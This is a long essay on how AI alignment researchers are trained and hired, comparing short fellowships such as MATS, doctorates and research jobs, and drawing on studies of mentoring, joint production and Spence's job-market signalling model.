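For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly an improved version of current language models, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can yet study a system from a future paradigm. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, too much reliance on theoretical argument was among the most common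 answers. But he interviewed nobody from MIRI, which several of the experts criticised, so the most prominent defenders of theory were absent.

Stuart Armstrong came to a similar view after years of theoretical work. With Rebecca Gorman, he studied image classifiers trained on pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matched the word, so the labels could have referred to either. The researchers wanted a classifier that could detect this ambiguity when it was later shown a smiling face with "sad" written on it. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) quotes an email in which Armstrong defended this narrow example. He thought that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for now, and that experiments would produce the next theoretical insights. Gorman agreed that aligning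 advanced AI was not just a larger version of the same problem, but wanted a version small enough to study now. She hoped that some of the methods would generalise, and called this "a hopeful statement".

Rob Bensinger, who has edited some of Soares's essays, replied that the two problems were as different as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. This is a good objection to the direct value of the research but a weaker one to its training value. A bridge design is of little use to someone building an elevator, but an engineer who has built bridges already knows how to calculate loads, test materials and look for ways a structure might fail. To reject the training argument too, Bensinger would have to show that the two alignment problems share fewer skills than bridges and elevators do.

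Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that people are bad at recognising progress towards a hard problem. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, he recalled language researchers who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that did nothing to solve the real problem of understanding, a position that became harder to hold as the networks improved. Gao admitted that when the early language model GPT-2 appeared, it was unclear whether its stories were a step towards general intelligence or a passing amusement. If even the people involved couldn't tell, a mentor should be cautious about calling a project irrelevant to the hard problems.

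### The case that easy projects lead people away from hard problems

Wentworth, who has trained newcomers at MATS, thinks most of the alignment field works on problems that are easy to approach instead of the ones that need to be solved. He offers two explanations, which have different implications for training.

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect, in which researchers with visible results are more likely to stay in the field. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months in a programme such as MATS. Alice works on getting AI systems to report what they know, correctly concludes that she is making no headway, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other to help people judge their answers. He gets some small but tangible results, so he and his funders carry on. Wentworth thinks Bob has made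 no progress on anything that matters. This selection effect can occur even if the projects don't make anyone worse at research.

The second explanation is psychological. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, glimpses the central difficulty, doesn't see where to start, and turns to something easier without noticing. She justifies the switch afterwards, for example by saying that the easier version will make useful progress. If a fellowship rewards Carol for this, it might strengthen the habit, which would be a negative effect of the training.

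Soares describes the same outcome but doesn't give Wentworth's account of people's motives. His impression is that most newcomers pursue research that overlaps little with the hard parts of the problem. He would be more hopeful if people made a hundred different attempts at those parts, even if he expected each to fail, than if they spent the same effort elsewhere.

The evidence for all this is thin. Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, and Wentworth apologises for speculating about what other researchers are thinking. One commenter thought the objections to both Alice's and Bob's topics were far from conclusive. If so, Alice may have given up too early. A later reviewer said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he criticised was a sensible preference for tractable work. Another reviewer found the essay insightful, but thought people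 could also do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity and research taste.

The two sides are closer on interpretability. Wentworth told Gao that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Soares also wants more interpretability research, although he thinks its present aims are too modest. A trainee who studies a toy network is therefore working in an area that both critics partly exempt from their criticism.

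Wentworth's own recommendations also rely on transfer. He has tried training people for the hard problems and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In his experience, people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know from another field and borrowing that field's tools. For practice, he suggests working on interesting unsolved problems, preferably outside AI.

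This is a bigger change, at least of subject, than going from a small language model to a large one. Skills could still carry over if the mathematics is common to both, as Wentworth believes. But research on transfer gives no reason to expect that solving hard problems in one field makes people better at hard problems in general. Physicists may also do well because they are exceptionally able, which is how Sala and colleagues explain people who excel in several fields.

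Benson-Tilsen proposes practice closer to the hard problems. He says beginners should invent or find a complete proposal for a safe and useful AI system, work out why it must fail, and repeat this with about five proposals before doing other work. He warns against starting with single components, because a proposal can appear to solve one part by moving the difficulty to another. He also wants mentors to give abstract advice, as a climbing coach might suggest trying more varied moves instead of saying where to put a foot.

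These exercises would let trainees practice working without a metric, while still getting some feedback when a colleague found a flaw they had missed. Benson-Tilsen bases his advice on about ten years of work on the hard problems and on mentoring whose success he says is unknown. He also warns that these problems attract less funding and mentorship. A fellow could spend a week or two on the exercises without giving up the main project, and would lose little if Benson-Tilsen's advice turned out to be wrong.

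### Execution or strategic understanding

A similar disagreement affects whom mentors choose. In an online exchange in late 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that fellows' technical ability had risen steadily, as measured by mentors' ratings, coding scores and later jobs. A critic from Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, thought the typical fellow had become worse, and said that half the fellows finishing the programme could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The critic suggested that the ratings might have risen because more mentors now wanted only skill in machine learning.

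Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows but largely accepted the explanation of the ratings. More and more mentors cared mainly about how well a fellow could carry out research, and he considered this a strength. He added that most of the technical mentors the critic admired seemed to share this preference and to believe that people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

The critic agreed that people can often apply skills from easy projects to hard alignment problems, but doubted that they would if they didn't care about the danger in the first place. The critic also thought that many mentors who do good research don't know what the field most needs, so a fellow might not learn it from them. Someone who had attended two MATS cohorts, about two years apart, said that most people in the later one were very concerned about the threat to humanity, though a few seemed never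 to have thought much about it.

Mentors who choose for execution expect someone who can run good experiments to pick up strategic judgment later. The research on graduate students that Feldon and colleagues cite gives a little support to the opposite order, since students seemed to learn to frame questions first. But framing a testable question is a much narrower skill than knowing which questions matter to humanity's survival, and fellows with research experience can probably frame testable questions already.

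Fellows also have reasons to put off learning strategy. Their careers benefit most from results that other people can easily recognise. Kidd said that MATS had repeatedly offered strategy workshops and reading groups, but engagement was low, and another commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for extensions. One mentor found most of the projects at a recent display of fellows' posters shallow. Years earlier, this mentor had spent a three-month internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, and believed it had led to deeper thinking later, though it was hard to be sure. The mentor had therefore begun choosing fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, but did not yet know how well this would work.

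### How a fellowship could measure transfer

A fellowship could test these views by randomly assigning projects to people it has already admitted. Each participating mentor would prepare two projects for each place, one with a known method and a clear metric and one on a question with no agreed formulation. The fellow would have to be willing to do either, and a coin toss would decide which one they did. Nobody would lose a place, so the trial would avoid the main objection to admitting people by lottery.

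All the fellows would take the same kinds of test before the project, at the end and a year later. In the first task, they would apply a familiar method to an unfamiliar model. In the second, they would investigate a larger model that might or might not contain a planted flaw. In the third, they would look for the fatal weakness in a complete alignment proposal, then write a plan for investigating a problem that has no metric. Experts would score the work without knowing which project each fellow had done.

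If the empirical researchers are right, fellows with the easier projects should do at least as well as the others on all three tasks. If skills carry over only to similar work, those fellows should do better than the others on the first task and worse on the third. The fellowship could also record what each fellow chooses to work on next, to test Wentworth's concern that easy projects lead people away from the hard problems.

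With 60 fellows in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for scores on the first round of tests. The two groups together would be roughly one summer cohort at MATS, if every mentor took part. Comparing them would only show which kind of project fellows learn more from. To find out whether they learn anything from either kind, the fellowship could also pay people on its waiting list to take the tests.

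Researchers could more easily check whether fellows who do well on easy projects later do well on hard ones. They probably do, but able people tend to do well on both, so the result would be weak evidence that skills carry over.

The experts' scores would be the weakest part of the trial. Wentworth and an empirical researcher might disagree about which research plan was better, so the fellowship would need judges from both sides and should report their scores separately. The planted flaws avoid this disagreement because they have a known answer. But problems with known answers are easier than the ones that worry Soares, so even a good result on the second task would leave some doubt about whether the skill carries over to those harder problems.

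## The doctorate as production of research and researchers at once

A doctorate gives a student time to fail at a hard problem and start again, which a 12-week fellowship rarely does. The student also produces research that the supervisor and the university's funders want for its own sake, and doing that research teaches the student to write better papers later.

### Joint production

Economists speak of joint production when one process yields two goods, and sheep farming is a standard example. Suppose a sheep costs $100 to raise, and the farmer sells the mutton for $70 and the wool for $40. An accountant could charge the whole $100 to the mutton, which makes the wool look free, or divide it in any other way. No division is correct, because the farmer needs the whole sheep to get either good. The sheep is worth raising because the mutton and wool together bring in $110, which is more than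 the sheep costs.

The farmer can still work out what a little more wool would cost. If another breed costs the same to raise but gives $55 of wool and $60 of mutton, switching gains the farmer $15 of wool for the loss of $10 of mutton, so it is worth doing.

The cost of a doctorate is just as hard to divide. The Center for AI Safety's estimate for doctoral funding included no training value, so it in effect charged the whole cost to the findings. A university that books the same money as spending on education charges it all to the training. These choices can make the research look expensive or free, but they don't change the total cost. The formula for a project's worth therefore subtracts the cost only once, from the combined value of the research and the training.

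### How much research students do

Larivière (2011), in *On the shoulders of students?*, matched the names of all 27,393 doctoral students enrolled in Quebec's universities between 2000 and 2007 with the bylines of journal articles. About nine in ten of the initial matches were wrong, mostly because other researchers had the same name, and he removed them with an algorithm and by hand. Doctoral students wrote or co-wrote about 30 per cent of the universities' papers in health, a similar share in natural sciences and engineering, 19 per cent in the social sciences, and 13 per cent in the arts and humanities.

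These shares overstate how much of the work students did, because a paper counts in full if one of its authors was a student. Papers with a student author had 18.9 authors on average and other papers had 9.8, mainly because of physics papers. The count also doesn't measure how many papers would have appeared anyway if a technician or postdoctoral researcher had done the student's part. But it leaves out most conference papers, which are a large part of the output in computer science.

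Students who published more during the doctorate also published more after it. Larivière calls this an obvious effect of involving students in research, but more capable students would probably publish more in both periods regardless of their training. Still, students contribute to enough papers that a supervisor has a stake in what they work on.

### When supervisor and student want different things

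Suppose a student knows how to build tests of whether language models mislead people, and can finish a paper on such tests every six months. Over the next year, the student could write two more of these papers, or learn to analyse the internal workings of models and finish only one paper. Suppose also that each paper is worth 3 units to the field. Writing two more papers on tests adds 1 unit to the value of the student's later work, and learning the new method adds 5.

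| Plan for the year | Papers | Later work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Learn the new method | 3 | 5 | 8 |

A supervisor who must list papers in a grant report will prefer to repeat the tests, even though the new method is worth more overall. The student's preference isn't a reliable guide either. If the new method added only 3 units to later work, a student thinking of their own future would still choose it, and the supervisor would be right to object.

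Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, found this conflict among 162 professors and 791 of their doctoral students in Japanese life science laboratories. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short run and better in the long run. Their supervisors bore the cost of the weaker early performance but generally didn't benefit from the later improvement, so they had a reason to direct students closely. Supervisors may give more capable students more freedom, but that alone would not explain why those students did worse at first.

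Some supervisors did make up for what they lost by training students, through the labour or growing reputation of former students. This typically happened when the students had explored less widely, which Shibayama argues makes their research less original. A professor can therefore gain from training people well within one line of work, while the field loses some variety.

### Who pays for skills that a student can take away

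The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why employers hesitate to teach skills that workers can use elsewhere. General training makes a worker more productive for many employers, while specific training does so only for the employer who provides it.

Suppose training costs a firm $20,000 and raises a worker's yearly output from $60,000 to $90,000. If the skill is general, other firms will now offer the worker close to $90,000. The first firm has to match them, so it never gets its $20,000 back. If the skill is useful only at the first firm, other firms still offer $60,000. The first firm can then pay $70,000 and keep the other $20,000 each year, which covers the cost of the training within a year.

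In a competitive market, workers have to pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. Many can't afford to, and others can't tell beforehand whether the training is any good, so workers get too little general training even when it would be worth more than it costs.

Doctoral students learn some skills that are mostly specific to their research group, such as knowing its code, and some that are general, such as designing a fair experiment. They pay for the general skills by living on a stipend. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on how AI safety grew apart from the universities, puts the average computer science stipend at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Training accounts for only part of that gap, since few new students could get a job at OpenAI.

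Authorship also gives supervisors a reason to train students. The supervisor's name usually goes on the student's papers, so both benefit when the student learns to publish, and the student gains evidence of ability that other employers can see. But authorship rewards teaching that soon leads to a paper, so it gives the supervisor in the example no reason to let the student spend a year on the new method.

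*A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, a 2013 essay on biomedical science, argues that US universities recruit doctoral students mainly as cheap labour. It reports that many professors vigorously deny this and point to their commitment to training. Both sides could be partly right, since a professor can care about students and still take on more of them because they are cheap. The professor's priorities show only when training students would mean getting less research done.

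Professors have feared that career training would hold back students' research. *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development* (Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis and colleagues, 2021) compared students at ten US universities who went to career panels, workshops, site visits or internships with students who did not. Among 1,742 students, the two groups' time to finish the doctorate differed by 1.6 months, within the margin of error. Among 1,698 students, the groups differed by less than a tenth of a paper, and the data were inconsistent with participants losing more than about two-thirds of a paper.

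Students chose whether to take part, so the results may hide a small negative effect if better-organised students were more likely to join. The most common activity was also a one-off workshop, which takes far less time than learning a new research method. The study is good evidence that supervisors can let students attend such events, but it provides little evidence about more time-consuming kinds of general training.

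Unlike Becker's firm, a charitable funder of alignment research benefits wherever in the field a trainee ends up, so it can pay for general skills without expecting to employ the trainee. This is a good economic reason for fellowships to exist. But the mentor still chooses many of the fellow's tasks, and a volunteer mentor who wants help with a research agenda has some of the same incentives as a professor.

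### What supervisors and colleagues contribute

Strong students seek out strong departments. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, got around this selection effect by studying a loss of professors that students had not chosen. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 18 per cent of the mathematics professors at German universities, most of them because they were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and the University of Berlin 5 of its 13, while Hamburg and several other universities lost none.

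Waldinger followed 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. He compared the change in students' results in departments where quality fell with the change in other departments.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
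| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 points |
| Lifetime citations (average) | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These large effects come from the quality of the whole department, not only from the loss of a student's own supervisor. The dismissals also caused upheaval, which might itself have harmed students. But some departments lost below-average professors, so their average quality rose despite the upheaval, which helps to separate the effect of quality from that of upheaval. Part of the effect on careers may reflect the loss of eminent people who could recommend students for posts, but this is less likely to explain the effect on dissertations.

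Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied individual mentors using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched scientists who would later win a prize with others who were similar at the time on measures including citations, number of students and university rank. They compared the matched scientists' students with those the future prizewinners had trained before winning.

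After adjustment for other differences, students of future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely as other students to win a prize themselves. Both groups took first jobs at universities of almost the same rank, which suggests that employers saw them as equally promising. For about the first ten years, the future prizewinners' students were cited less, 28 times a year against 37, and then they moved ahead. Matching can't rule out that the future prizewinners chose students with qualities the records don't contain, and well-connected mentors may also help former students win prizes.

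Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they moved away from their mentor's topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Students who wrote every paper with their mentor had less than a quarter of the odds of winning a prize that students who wrote none with their mentor had. This fits Shibayama's finding that students with more autonomy start slowly but do better later, although people with good ideas of their own are also more likely to leave a mentor's topic.

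Professors may not teach students the most from day to day. In *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development* (2019), Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed 336 biology students at 53 US universities for four years. As in the study of boot camps, they measured skill by blind scoring of students' own writing. About half of the 297 students in the analysis had scores that stayed flat or fell slightly, so it isn't safe to assume that time in a doctorate brings skill.

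Students in groups where postdoctoral researchers took an active part in discussions had about four times the odds of improving steadily. This is less than four times the chance. If 20 per cent of students would otherwise improve steadily, about 51 per cent would in these groups. Having postdoctoral researchers in the group made no clear difference unless they took part in discussions. The supervisor's activities did not predict improvement.

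The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds from 1.6 to 11 times, and the team tested many possible predictors, so some of the result may be luck. Supervisors may still matter, because they choose who joins the group and good ones attract good colleagues, which could be how strong departments helped the German mathematicians. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined the careers of more than 95,000 scientists and found that students with several supervisors went on to train more students of their own than those with one.

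Given these findings, someone who wants to learn alignment research should 
consider the other people in a group at least as important as the supervisor's reputation. A student who is the only person in a department working on alignment has no colleague nearby to point out common mistakes.

### The doctorate compared with a fellowship or a job

| | Doctorate | Fellowship | Research job |
|---|---|---|---|
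| Length | 3–7 years | 10 weeks to 5 months, sometimes extended | Open-ended |
| Freedom | Often high, but depends on the supervisor and the grant | Limited by the mentor's agenda and the time | Usually follows the employer's agenda |
| Supervision | Skilled in research, not always in alignment | By someone who works on the problem, for a short time | By a manager and a team on the same problem |
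| Computing and models | Limited, with little inside access to the leading models | A modest budget, mostly for open or public models | Best at the leading companies, but uneven |
| Formal standing | A degree, which professors need | No degree | A work record, though employers may restrict publication |

Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, defends the doctorate in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), an essay he wrote with Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan. He recommends it for people who want to become research leads, who set a research agenda and decide how to respond to results. Someone who wants to carry out other people's experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a good team.

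Gleave's argument for the doctorate rests on the feedback students get from an experienced mentor, who can often judge within a week an idea that would take six months to test. A doctorate also comes with three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more risky agendas. In a job, the employer has usually chosen the agenda. An independent researcher is free to choose but usually has no mentor.

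Students don't always get that freedom. In a small Quebec survey that Larivière cites, more than 92 per cent of graduate students said their supervisor had helped define their project. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, warns that some professors hire students for a project that a grant has already fixed. Such a student gives up years of salary without getting the main thing a doctorate offers.

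The same essay disputes that doctorates provide good feedback, because projects last for months or years, a student may see the supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not know the topic. It argues that companies and nonprofits usually offer closer supervision, but accepts that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution. It also agrees with Gleave that doctorates build research taste, because students can have ideas, watch them fail and try again.

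A commenter on Gleave's essay argued, more harshly, that many doctorates teach bad methods and writing that obscures more than it explains. Gleave agreed that students should avoid supervisors who teach this way, but said even an ordinary doctorate drills people in basics such as comparing a result with a simple baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these missing from the work of AI safety researchers who have had neither a doctorate nor close mentoring.

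Gleave concedes that a doctorate does very little to teach people to judge whether a result matters for safety. A fellowship, by contrast, offers a mentor who knows the problem but only a few months of training. Students can combine the two by doing a fellowship before or during the doctorate.

Computing power is a more obvious weakness of universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. But few alignment projects involve training such a model. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* calls access to computing a "medium-sized deal", since students can do interpretability, build benchmarks, attack models to find weaknesses, or test an idea on a small model and hope that a company takes it up, though its author had dropped many ideas for lack of computing power.

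A fellowship only partly solves this. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $8,000 a month for computing, which is plenty for experiments on small models but does not give them access to companies' unreleased models. A job at a company may not provide that access either. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, but according to the article, some employees report having little more access than academics.

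Companies can also keep their researchers from publishing. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large review process there was more concerned with appearances than with rigour, and that it affected which projects people were willing to start. In Becker's terms, an employee may learn a general skill and be unable to show it to anyone else. Doctoral students can usually publish, and they have to defend their work to reviewers outside alignment. This could help address a complaint from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods.

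Publishing takes time, though. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and he compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *AI safety technical research* that the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate. This is weak evidence that the doctorate made them research leads, because students at the best programmes can already do some research when they arrive. The same guide says that a top-20 machine learning programme will probably expect applicants to have led a workshop paper and contributed to a major conference paper. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* notes that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Their cases show that the degree isn't required, though two exceptional people don't establish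 what most should do.

Some recent advice favours much quicker routes. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in May 2026 that people could move into work on AI risk within months by reading intensively, asking organisations what would make them good candidates, and completing one project to show employers. His advice was for people with many different skills, most of whom would not become research leads. A reader of *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* instead recommended a doctorate to people who want to do research. The reader called it the easiest research funding to get for someone without a PhD, and pointed out that students can still attend fellowships and other training.

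How much useful work a student loses by doing a doctorate depends largely on its subject. Another commenter told Gleave that doctoral students spend most of their time on research, so those who work on AI safety are already contributing. If such a student does half as much useful research each year as they would in a job, they lose the equivalent of two and a half years of work over a five-year doctorate. If the topic has nothing to do with safety, they lose all five years, and the training alone has to make up for the loss.

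A student also doesn't have to commit to all five years at the start. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for people finishing programmes such as MATS without firm plans, argued that applying takes little effort and that a student can leave if something better comes up. The person who left the German doctorate had planned from the beginning to reconsider, found that this made leaving easier, and thought many others stay too long because quitting feels like failure. A prospective student could set a date to decide whether to continue, perhaps after the first year, and write down beforehand what they would need to have learnt by then to stay.

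## Research output as a hiring credential

A fellowship doesn't end in a degree, so a fellow who applies for a research post usually offers a paper as evidence of ability. A paper can raise an employer's opinion of its author even if the project didn't make the author better at research. Suppose two fellows write equally good papers and both get jobs at a safety organisation. One learnt to design a fair experiment during the project. The other already knew how, and gained only the evidence they had lacked to show an employer.

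The training value of the second fellow's project depends on whether employers make better use of people once they know how good they are.

### When a paper separates strong candidates from weak ones

A credential can be informative even if earning it teaches nothing. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed this with a model that assumes education doesn't make people more productive. Employers can still use education to judge candidates' ability if less capable people need more time, money or effort to get it. If the burden were the same for everyone, any pay that made education worthwhile for strong candidates would make it worthwhile for weak ones too.

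The same reasoning applies to papers. Suppose employers can't tell strong candidates from weak ones, so they offer $200,000 for a year's work to anyone with a paper and $100,000 to anyone without.

| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's work to the employer | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of writing a paper, in time and effort | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Pay minus cost, with a paper | $140,000 | $80,000 |
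| Pay without a paper | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A strong candidate gains $40,000 by writing a paper, and a weak one would lose $20,000. Only strong candidates write papers, so employers find that people with papers really are worth $200,000, and they keep making the same offers. In general, a paper separates the two groups when

cost to the strong < extra pay for having a paper < cost to the weak

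Many requirements satisfy this condition. If employers wanted one and a half papers' worth of work, the cost would rise to $90,000 for strong candidates and $180,000 for others, and still only strong candidates would meet the requirement. Employers would learn nothing more, but each strong candidate would spend another $30,000 worth of effort.

### Private gains and gains to the field

In this example, the paper is worth $40,000 to its author and nothing to anyone else. If half the candidates are strong and nobody writes papers, employers pay everyone the average, $150,000. If strong candidates write papers, weak candidates get $100,000 and strong ones keep $140,000 after the cost of writing them, so both groups are worse off. If only a fifth are strong, the average is $120,000, and strong candidates gain from papers. The total amount of work done is still the same, so their gain comes from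 employers no longer paying weak candidates more than their work is worth.

Information about a candidate's ability is useful to the field when it changes which job they get. Suppose an organisation needs one person to lead a project and another to run experiments under supervision. A strong candidate produces $200,000 of value as leader and a weak one produces nothing, while either produces $100,000 in the supervised job. If the organisation has one candidate of each kind, it gets $300,000 of value when the strong one leads and $100,000 when the weak one does, so choosing at random yields $200,000 on average. A paper that reveals which candidate is strong is therefore worth $100,000 to the organisation. If the paper costs $60,000 to write, the net gain is $40,000.

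A two-week work trial that revealed the same thing for $10,000 would be better still. Spence accepted that education can be socially useful by putting the right people in the right jobs, and said that its efficiency has to be judged against realistic alternatives. A real paper may also contain a useful finding and teach its author something.

Alignment organisations probably have many posts like the project leader's, because an employee who turns out to need a lot of help takes time from the few people able to give it.

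### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for and what limits their hiring. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations to cover a range of funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so the conclusions about governance are based on fewer interviews.

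MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many interviewees held each view. It was also raising money for its fellowship when it published the report, so it had an interest in finding that employers need fellowships. But some of its findings are unflattering to programmes like its own, which makes the report more credible.

The interviewees' main difficulty was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so an organisation may be unable to take on more people even when it has the money. Internal limits on staff numbers held back some larger organisations that had the capacity to grow. Because supervision is scarce, organisations look for people who need little of it, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately.

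A bad hire does such an employer a lot of harm, so it wants better evidence than a CV. According to MATS Research, the most persuasive evidence is having worked with the candidate directly, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who has, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. A paper shows that a project succeeded, but a collaborator also knows who had the idea, how much help the candidate needed, and how they responded when the first experiment failed.

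Spence's paper suggests why an employer can believe a mentor's endorsement. Job seekers are in the market only occasionally and have little to lose by exaggerating, so employers rely on signals that are hard to fake. A mentor who recommends fellows to the same few organisations every year has more at stake, because if one glowing reference turns out to be wrong, employers will discount the next. The people MATS interviewed put little trust in ordinary academic references, and one complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

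Interviewees wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little extra work, since MATS already collects ratings from mentors. But a mentor who knows that a rating will decide whether a fellow gets a job may be more generous than one filling in a private form. MATS could check for this by comparing the ratings with how employers judge the same fellows a year later.

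The interviewees also wanted both longer and shorter periods of observation. Some said three-month projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. These requests are compatible because they concern different qualities. Four weeks may be enough to see whether someone writes sound code and works well with a team, but it is too short to see whether they can choose a good problem, for the same reason that it is too short to learn to choose one.

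Four-week trials would be mostly screening, so a fellowship that adopted them might place more people in jobs while training them less.

### Contacts and portfolios in Poland

Employers' views about what persuades them are only indirect evidence of how much a contact or a piece of work changes someone's chance of getting a job. The randomised study by Athey and Palikot measures this more directly, though in a different labour market. They studied two programmes run by Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women with some technical skills move into technology jobs.

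In the mentoring programme, each participant had weekly one-to-one sessions for four months with a woman established in the industry. Mentors said their main contribution was networking, including introductions to hiring managers. Each mentor named two applicants and was randomly assigned one of them to mentor. Of 160 mentors, 151 agreed to this, so MATS's mentors might also accept a random choice between two finalists.

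The other programme, Challenges, helped women build a portfolio. It ran online, cost about $15 a person, and consisted of six fortnightly assignments that led to a finished piece of work, such as a mobile app design. Athey and Palikot designed it after hiring managers at 12 Polish technology firms told them female applicants lacked evidence of practical experience.

| | Mentoring | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
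| In a technology job after 12 months: control group | 46% | 27% |
| In a technology job after 12 months: programme group | 61% | 38% |
| Difference | 15 points | 11 points |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 4 to 26 points | 2 to 21 points |
| Change in LinkedIn connections | +53 | no clear change |

The control groups differ because mentors had picked promising applicants for the first programme, so the table doesn't show which programme would work better for the same people. About half of the mentoring effect came from women taking technology jobs instead of other jobs. The portfolio result includes the 22 per cent of admitted women who never submitted an assignment, so the effect on those who did the work was probably larger.

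The portfolio programme raised technology employment by 28 points among women with less than five years of work experience and had no effect among the rest. The mentoring programme raised it by 20 points among the more experienced women and had no effect among the less experienced. Athey and Palikot conclude that the less experienced women mainly lacked proof of their skills, while the more experienced women lacked contacts in the industry.

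Mentors' standing also seemed to matter more than their mentoring experience. Mentors with management experience raised employment by 26 points, while the others did not raise it at all. First-time mentors did about as well as those who had mentored before. Managers may know more people who are hiring. But they also chose applicants with weaker job prospects, who had more room to improve, so the difference may partly reflect whom they picked.

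The study doesn't separate the effects of contacts and signals from the effect of learning. Mentors reviewed participants' code as well as introducing them to employers, and people who completed the six assignments probably learned from them. In an earlier version of the paper, Athey and Palikot wrote that they could not separate the effect of signalling. The strongest evidence that contacts mattered is that mentoring enlarged participants' networks and the portfolio programme did not, although both helped people get jobs.

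If the pattern held in alignment, a new graduate would gain most from a public project, and an engineer with ten years in industry from a mentor who knows the employers. There are several reasons to doubt it would hold fully.

- Poland had a large and growing technology industry, with about 250,000 workers and wages rising by 9 per cent a year. Alignment has far fewer research posts, so one fellow's success is more likely to come at another's expense.
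- The portfolios showed that someone could do a junior job in design or programming. A research employer also wants to know whether a candidate can choose what to work on, which is harder to demonstrate in a set assignment.
- The women faced employers who underestimated their technical ability, so proof of skill may have been unusually valuable to them.
- Mentoring seemed to do more for women in small towns (26 points) than for those in Warsaw (3 points), though the difference could be due to chance. A fellow who already works among alignment researchers in Berkeley may be more like the women in Warsaw.
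- The portfolio programme began in February 2022, before ChatGPT. A portfolio of that kind now takes much less effort to produce.

The outcome was also employment, so the study can't show whether the women did better work than the people employers would otherwise have hired.

### What job advertisements ask for

Recent advertisements for alignment posts ask for evidence of good research, but most don't require it to be a paper. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, has sometimes required papers and sometimes not. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, with a June 2026 deadline, is for a team studying whether models can evade oversight. It requires a record of high-quality work, which can be papers, blog posts or other public contributions. Research scientists must also show good research taste, write sound proposals and find flaws in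 safety arguments. Training through a programme such as MATS counts in an applicant's favour but isn't required.

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which has a September 2026 deadline, is more traditional. It lists peer-reviewed publications at leading machine learning conferences or journals as signs of a good fit, though only as examples of expertise. Requirements can therefore differ between teams in one organisation, and a fellow with only a well-received blog post would have a better chance with the first team than with the second.

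Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* puts engineering first. Anthropic wants significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some experience of empirical AI research. Having written papers is an advantage but not a requirement, and candidates don't need formal credentials. Anthropic was still using this wording in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted at the end of June.

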